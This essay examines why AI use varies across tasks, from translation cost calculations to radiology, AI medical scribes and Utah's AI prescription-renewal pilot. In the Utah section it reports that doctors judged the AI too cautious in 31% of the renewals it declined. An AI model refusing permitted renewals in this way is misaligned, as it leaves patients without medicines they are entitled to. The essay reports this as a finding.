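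| Document | Cost of an error | Machine alone | Machine with review | Human translator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menu | $20 | $1 | $50 | $100 |
| Pump manual | $5,000 | $250 | $125 | $150 |
| Consent form for surgery | $100,000 | $5,000 | $1,550 | $1,100 |

The client can't read any of the three translations, but the cheapest choice still depends on the cost of an error. Using the machine alone is cheapest if an error costs less than about $1,400. Adding a review is cheapest from there to $10,000, and hiring a translator for the whole job is cheapest above that. If the machine's error rate fell from 5% to 2% and nothing else changed, using the machine alone would be cheapest for errors costing up to $10,000. Better models can therefore lead people to use AI for more serious documents without making the translations any easier to check.

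An automatic check also affects this calculation, by making errors less likely to go unnoticed. In software, tests often catch some errors early, and developers can often undo a bad change to a website within minutes because they keep old versions of their code. An error that has already caused a system to send thousands of wrong payments costs far more, however good the tests were. The production engineers described earlier lack both advantages, since they tend to discover mistakes through an incident on a live service.

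If both factors matter, people should use AI least where errors are hard to notice and serious, and should make some use of it where errors are either easy to notice or minor. The survey results for legal research and compliance checks fit the first prediction, since errors are serious in both tasks and workers use AI far more for the one where they are easier to catch. Everyday translation is an example of the second, since its errors are hard to catch but minor.

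### Courts, hospitals and novels

Courts and hospitals rely on human translators for some of their work, partly because of the law. American federal courts have used certified interpreters under a law passed in 1978. A 2024 rule from the US health department requires hospitals and clinics that receive federal money to have a qualified human translator review any machine translation of a text that is critical to a patient's rights or care, or where accuracy is essential. The rule therefore treats a consent form differently from a poster about parking.

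These laws address a problem the table leaves out, which is that the person who chooses the translation may not be the one harmed by a mistake. A hospital that saves $100 on a translator keeps the money, while the patient bears most of the risk. Without a rule, such a buyer may use AI for more serious texts than the expected totals justify. A forecaster should therefore consider who bears the harm from an error as well as how large it is. The health rule also lets the hospital start from a machine's draft, so it limits automation but leaves room for assistance.

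Literature doesn't fit this explanation. A badly translated line of a novel injures nobody, and the publisher can correct it in a later edition. Yet many literary translators assumed that AI could never do their work because literary translation is too stylistically and emotionally complex, according to an essay in Latin American Literature Today (2025). The essay warns that publishers eager to cut the cost of skilled labour may use AI anyway, and compares this to Henry Ford's replacement of skilled mechanics with an assembly line. It was written from within the profession and doesn't count machine-translated novels. If human translators keep this work, it will more likely be because readers care who wrote the sentences, as buyers of art prints do, or because nobody can agree on a score for style that would help to train a model.

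Software and translation together show that AI can be widely used for a task without a reliable way to check the result. They don't show how much such a check increases use. Software differs from translation in having tests, but also in how easily people can undo mistakes, how much AI companies have invested and who chooses the tools. With only two cases, any of these could explain a difference in use equally well. Because AI use is common in both, comparing them also reveals little about what keeps AI out of other work. Comparisons within one field would be more informative. For example, a translation agency's order records cover menus, manuals and contracts in the same pair of languages. These jobs differ mainly in how much a mistake would cost and who would pay for it.

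## Radiology and medical notes: two uses of AI in one profession

Doctors train in similar ways, answer to the same licensing boards and buy similar insurance. If they use AI more for one task than for another, the task itself is more likely to be the reason than it would be if programmers used AI more than translators. AI use is documented well enough to compare in three medical tasks: reading scans, writing up consultations and renewing prescriptions.

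### A forecast about radiologists

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do this work better than they do within five years, or ten at most (Quiroz-Gutierrez, Fortune, 2026).

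Reading scans looked ideal for AI. The input is an image, and the output can be a label such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". Nearly every X-ray, CT and MRI scan in the United States is available in digital form, according to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*. A biopsy or a panel of experts can often establish what a scan showed, which gives developers correct answers to train on. In the checking view's terms, a program can score the task in training.

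AI soon outperformed radiologists on tests, as Hinton had expected. Mousa's 2025 article *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes CheXNet, a free model from 2017 that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists and takes less than a second per scan. Companies have since released models that beat radiologists on benchmarks for hundreds of diseases. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has cleared more than 700 radiology models, about three quarters of all the medical AI devices it has cleared.

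But hospitals kept hiring radiologists. American training programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology posts in 2025, 4% more than the year before. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, has increased its radiology staff by 55% since 2016, to 400, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. Mousa cites an estimate that radiologists earned $520,000 on average in 2025, 48% more than in 2015. The estimate in Fortune is $571,000.

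Faster reading has increased radiologists' workload before. When Vancouver General Hospital replaced film with digital images, its radiologists became 27% more productive on plain X-rays and 98% more productive on CT scans within a year. Around the same time, American doctors ordered more scans, and imaging per 1,000 insured patients rose 60% between 2000 and 2008.

Hinton has since said that he spoke too broadly in 2016 and meant only image analysis, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He thinks he was wrong about the timing but not the direction, and now expects AI and radiologists to interpret most images together. The economist Joshua Gans found the 2016 talk compelling when he heard it, but the book he later wrote with colleagues listed five roles that people would keep, at least for a while, including choosing which image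 to take and overruling the machine (Gans quotes the passage in his newsletter).

Staff numbers reflect hospitals' need for radiologists and don't measure how much radiologists use AI. Fortune (2024) reported an estimate that 2% of radiology practices used AI. Mousa cites an investigation from the same year in which 48% of radiologists used it in their practice. Part of the gap must arise because the first estimate counts practices, so one with three doctors weighs as much as one with 400, while the second counts radiologists. *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*, a 2026 opinion article in AuntMinnie, put the share at roughly half of American radiologists. According to CNN, they use AI to decide which scans to read first, sharpen images and help summarise reports. The forecast that AI would replace radiologists was wrong, but about half of them use it.

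### Paying doctors to use the software

Radiologists used an earlier kind of AI, called computer-aided diagnosis, to help read mammograms, the X-rays used to screen women for breast cancer. The software marked suspicious areas for the radiologist to look at. According to Mousa, the FDA approved it in 1998, and from 2001 Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, paid radiologists $7 more for each screening mammogram they read with it. By 2010 radiologists used it for about 74% of the country's mammograms.

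One study covered 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics between 1998 and 2002. At the seven clinics that adopted software to help detect cancer, doctors carried out 20% more biopsies but found no more cancer than before.

Some film readers relied on the software too much. In a 2004 trial, specialists who saw the software's marks found barely half of the cancers, while another group reading the same films without marks found 68%. The gap was largest for cancers the software had missed, apparently because doctors assumed an unmarked film showed no cancer.

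Medicare stopped the extra payment in 2018. The episode is the best evidence that payment can spread AI among doctors, because a tool with little medical benefit reached three quarters of its market. Favourable early trials also encouraged its use. If payment was the main reason, use should have fallen after 2018, though a clinic that already owns the software saves little by switching it off.

### The Swedish mammography trial

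Newer AI has done much better in MASAI, a trial within Sweden's national screening programme. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women aged 40 to 74 to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, the standard practice in Sweden. In the other group, AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and highlighted suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

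The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years. A screening method that misses more cancers should lead to more interval cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results.

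| Measure | Two radiologists | AI-supported reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 73.8% | about 80% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Reading work | baseline | 44% less |

The figure of about 80% follows from the other results, given that AI-supported reading also found 29% more cancers at screening. Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, because some would never have harmed the woman. But some of the extra cancers found here were probably dangerous, since the AI group later had 21% fewer large interval tumours and 27% fewer of the more aggressive types.

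The difference in interval cancers, about 82 cases against 93, could be chance. The trial showed that AI-supported reading is not meaningfully worse than reading by two radiologists, which is what it was designed to show. According to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, this is the only randomised trial of its kind to have reported results. The trial covered one question on one kind of image in one country.

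The 44% saving is large, but a person still read every mammogram. Readings per woman fell from two to about 1.1, so AI mostly replaced the second reader. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so there is no second reader to replace. The same AI would add a check there, as the older software did, without removing any work. How much AI helps a clinic can therefore depend on the clinic's existing rules, even with the same model and images.

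### Obstacles to reading scans without a radiologist

Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, has said that AI could already replace a great many radiologists. An opinion article in AuntMinnie quotes him and disagrees, and the history of AI in radiology gives several reasons for caution.

A model that does well on benchmarks may do worse at a new hospital. Mousa reports that performance can drop by as much as 20 percentage points on data from other hospitals, because they use different machines and record images differently. Of the 2024 models whose developers reported the number of test sites, 38% had been tested at only one hospital. One radiologist told her of a model that labels surgical staples as bleeding. Each hospital therefore has to check a model on its own patients before using it, a fixed cost of the kind that discourages small users.

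Most models are also built for only one question, such as whether a chest scan shows a broken rib. About 60% of the models are for stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for a minority of scans. A radiologist would need dozens of models to cover an ordinary day's work. These limits apply to models from 2025 and earlier, and general models that read many kinds of image may remove them.

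Regulation is a second obstacle. The FDA requires the maker of a tool that helps doctors to show only that it matches tools already on sale, but the maker of a tool that works alone must also show that it will reject any image it can't handle. IDx-DR, which screens for eye damage from diabetes, is one of the few to have passed. It accepts only adults not already diagnosed with such damage, needs two photographs of a set quality, and refers the patient to a specialist if glare or poor focus spoils them. Makers need new approval when they retrain a model, so hospitals tend to get older technology than laboratories have.

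Insurers are another obstacle. Diagnostic errors lead to about a third of American malpractice payouts, and one faulty program could harm many patients at once. Many malpractice policies now cover only readings that a licensed physician has reviewed, and one insurer sells a clause labelled "Absolute AI Exclusion". The maker of IDx-DR works around these limits by promising to compensate clinics for the software's errors if they follow the instructions.

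A radiologist who is free to use AI is still responsible for the result, so she will probably check it. MedicalBrief reports that this checking is likely to wipe out many of the expected savings. Suppose a scan takes her ten minutes to read. If AI marks a tumour, she can check that spot in a minute. If AI finds nothing, she has to look at the whole image to confirm it, which takes nearly the full ten. The MASAI figures imply that only about 7 women in 1,000 had cancer, so almost every check in screening is slow. The confirmed diagnoses that help to train the model come too late for her to use in checking its results.

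Deciding which scan to read first involves no such check. The radiologist will read them all anyway, so a mistake in the order causes a delay rather than a missed diagnosis. This may be why prioritizing scans is among the most common uses.

The last obstacle is that radiologists do more than read images. A study of staff radiologists at three hospitals in 2012 found that they spent only 36% of their time interpreting images and the rest supervising scans, teaching and talking to other doctors. If AI halved the reading time, it would free 18% of their day. The figure is old, and a reader of Mousa's article objects that many radiologists now work from home and do little except read, so their other duties protect their jobs less. These duties help explain why hospitals still need radiologists, but they don't give radiologists a reason to avoid AI when reading images.

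### Notes that write themselves, and the doctor who signs them

Doctors often spend two hours on paperwork for each hour with patients, according to Paul Lukac of UCLA Health, a California hospital group. An AI scribe takes over part of this paperwork by recording the conversation with the patient and drafting the note for the medical record. The doctor then reads, corrects and signs the note.

The doctor can check this draft much faster than a radiologist can check a scan, because she is comparing a page of text with a conversation she just had. The check isn't perfect, since a missing detail is harder to notice than a wrong one, and a doctor who reviews twelve notes at the end of the day has to remember twelve patients. 24x7 reports that concerns about accuracy remain despite growing evidence of benefit. But a wrong note usually harms someone only if another person acts on it, so there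 is often time to correct it.

Two randomised trials appeared in December 2025. In one, *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025) assigned 238 outpatient physicians from 14 specialties at one medical centre to use one of two commercial scribes or write notes their usual way for two months. UCLA Health reports in *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* that the tools may also improve doctors' well-being, and calls for longer trials in more places.

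The other trial, in Wisconsin, gave AI scribes to 66 clinicians in three waves of 22, in random order, and compared those who had one with those still waiting (UW Health, *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being*). Clinicians with a scribe spent less time on notes and felt less exhausted. Their sense of professional fulfilment did not rise significantly, according to Consultant360. Both trials were small. Clinicians also knew whether they had a scribe, so some of the improvement in how they felt may come from expecting to feel better.

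In a larger comparison, Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, found that only 32% of AI scribe users used the tool for more than half of their visits. These frequent users cut their documentation time by three times as much as the others did. They may have used it more because it suited their work, so a reluctant colleague who used it as often might gain less. Work outside normal hours did not differ significantly between clinicians with and without a scribe.

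The 32% figure shows that having a tool whose output is quick to check doesn't guarantee heavy use. All of these clinicians had the scribe and could check its drafts in the same way. Some visits produce only a few lines of notes, some patients may not want to be recorded, and some doctors may think by writing.

Extra revenue explains little of the spread of AI scribes. Doctors who used one saw slightly more patients, which brought in an extra $167 a month per clinician. A radiologist paid $7 extra per mammogram would earn about the same amount from 24 mammograms. Yet Mass General Brigham says the use of scribes is expanding rapidly across American health care, so hospitals must be buying them mainly for other reasons, such as keeping tired doctors from leaving.

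Bick and colleagues found low AI use among workers who prepare medical documents, but those workers include secretaries, and hospitals may not have bought AI scribes for them.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Authorising drug refills, the earlier example, is a task that AI could speed up but that doesn't appear in Claude's logs. The law is an obvious reason, since state and federal laws reserve prescribing for licensed professionals (ABC News, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026). If the law is the main obstacle, people should start using AI for refills once a government lifts the restriction.

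Utah has partly done so. In January 2026 its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy signed a 12-month agreement with the company Doctronic, under a programme that lets the state waive laws for companies testing new technology. The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The AI may renew about 190 medicines that a doctor has already prescribed, for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new medicine, change a treatment or handle addictive drugs, according to the office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

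A patient confirms who she is, chooses her medicine, answers a chatbot's questions and pays $4. The system looks up her prescription in a national pharmacy database, then either approves the renewal or passes her to one of the company's doctors. Doctors must review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before anything goes to a pharmacy, and the next 1,000 afterwards. The AI is then permitted to work mostly alone.

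In the first five months, Doctronic's AI recommended renewing the prescription in 72% of cases, and the doctors reviewing them agreed 91% of the time, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. When the AI declined to renew, the doctors thought it too cautious in 31% of cases. These are the company's own figures, and the state has begun an independent review.

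But few people have used it. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports data that journalists obtained from the state. Between January and September, patients made 2,317 requests, or about nine a day in a state of roughly 3.5 million people. The AI completed fewer than 600 of them. That is hard to reconcile with a 72% approval rate unless many requests ended before the AI made a recommendation, perhaps because the medicine wasn't on the list or the patient gave up.

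The low number of renewals also delays the move to automation. As of April, leaving the first phase required 250 renewals in each of nine groups of medicines, or 2,250 in total (Deseret News, 2026). If the AI keeps completing fewer than 600 every nine months, it will need almost three years to reach that total, but the agreement lasts one year. In August doctors were still reviewing every request.

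Renewals are also hard to check. Some of the listed medicines, such as those for an underactive thyroid, call for blood tests, and neither the company nor the state has published anything showing that the AI can see a patient's test results or doctor's notes. A reviewing doctor who sees only what the AI has collected can agree with it and still be wrong. Alan Smith, who chairs Utah's medical licensing board, often finds that a patient's condition has changed after six months. In April 2026 the board asked the state to suspend the pilot.

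The state answers that ordinary renewals aren't especially careful either, since doctors often approve them from a queue after a limited review (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Policy Memorandum*, 2026). This is a fair reply about safety, and it also suggests why demand is low. A patient whose own doctor approves a renewal in a few seconds has little reason to pay for a chatbot to do it. The service is worth most to people without a regular doctor, but they are less likely to have a prescription to renew.

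Nobody yet knows who would pay for a serious mistake by the AI. When a doctor renews a medicine wrongly, the patient can complain to a licensing board or sue. If the AI does, the blame could fall on Doctronic, its doctors, the state or the pharmacy. Doctronic's terms cap damages and send disputes to private arbitration. The company says it has a malpractice policy for its AI, but the law professor Michelle Mello told Marketplace that the courts have not yet decided how liability works in such cases (*Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, 2026).

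Permission to use AI in medicine is spreading faster than its use. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that in October Utah approved another company's AI to write first prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review and prices from $4.99 a month. Lawmakers in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to license AI medical services. By contrast, the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* presentation lists note-taking among the benefits of AI that are "available now". It also mentions some 40 proposals for new pilots that state officials still have to assess.

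### Which explanation fits all three tasks

Capability on tests is the weakest predictor of AI use in these cases. A model beat radiologists on a benchmark in 2017, and doctors agreed with most of the renewals that AI recommended, yet people still do nearly all of both tasks. Capability in real hospitals is a better predictor, as the early mammography software shows. The success of MASAI suggests that clinics will use AI more as models improve, at least where it can save them the work of a second reader.

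Payment can spread a tool that does little good, but AI scribes spread without bringing in much extra income, and renewals stayed rare at $4 each. Payment seems to speed up use in some cases without being necessary or sufficient for it.

Ease of checking explains why an AI scribe can save a doctor time while an AI second opinion on a scan often can't. It explains renewals less well, because a doctor can approve one in seconds if she is willing to rely on what the AI has collected. The check is slow because she is responsible for the patient and so has to find out what is missing.

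Responsibility therefore fits the three tasks best, as a limit on automation. Doctors use AI for scans and notes because they still sign the result. Swedish clinics in the trial could drop most second readings because a first reader was still responsible for each woman's result. Tools that act without a doctor's signature are rare in all three tasks. Responsibility predicts poorly where doctors use AI as an assistant, since about half of radiologists use it although they are among the doctors patients sue most.

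The evidence for this is still thin, because in medicine the law, insurance and professional duty nearly always encourage or discourage the same uses of AI. IDx-DR offers one way to separate their effects, since its maker takes on the clinic's liability. If clinics use it much more than other FDA-cleared autonomous tools whose makers don't accept liability, liability matters in its own right. Utah could offer another test if a group of medicines reaches the point where no doctor reviews each request. If requests then stay at about nine a day, the doctor's signature was not keeping patients away.
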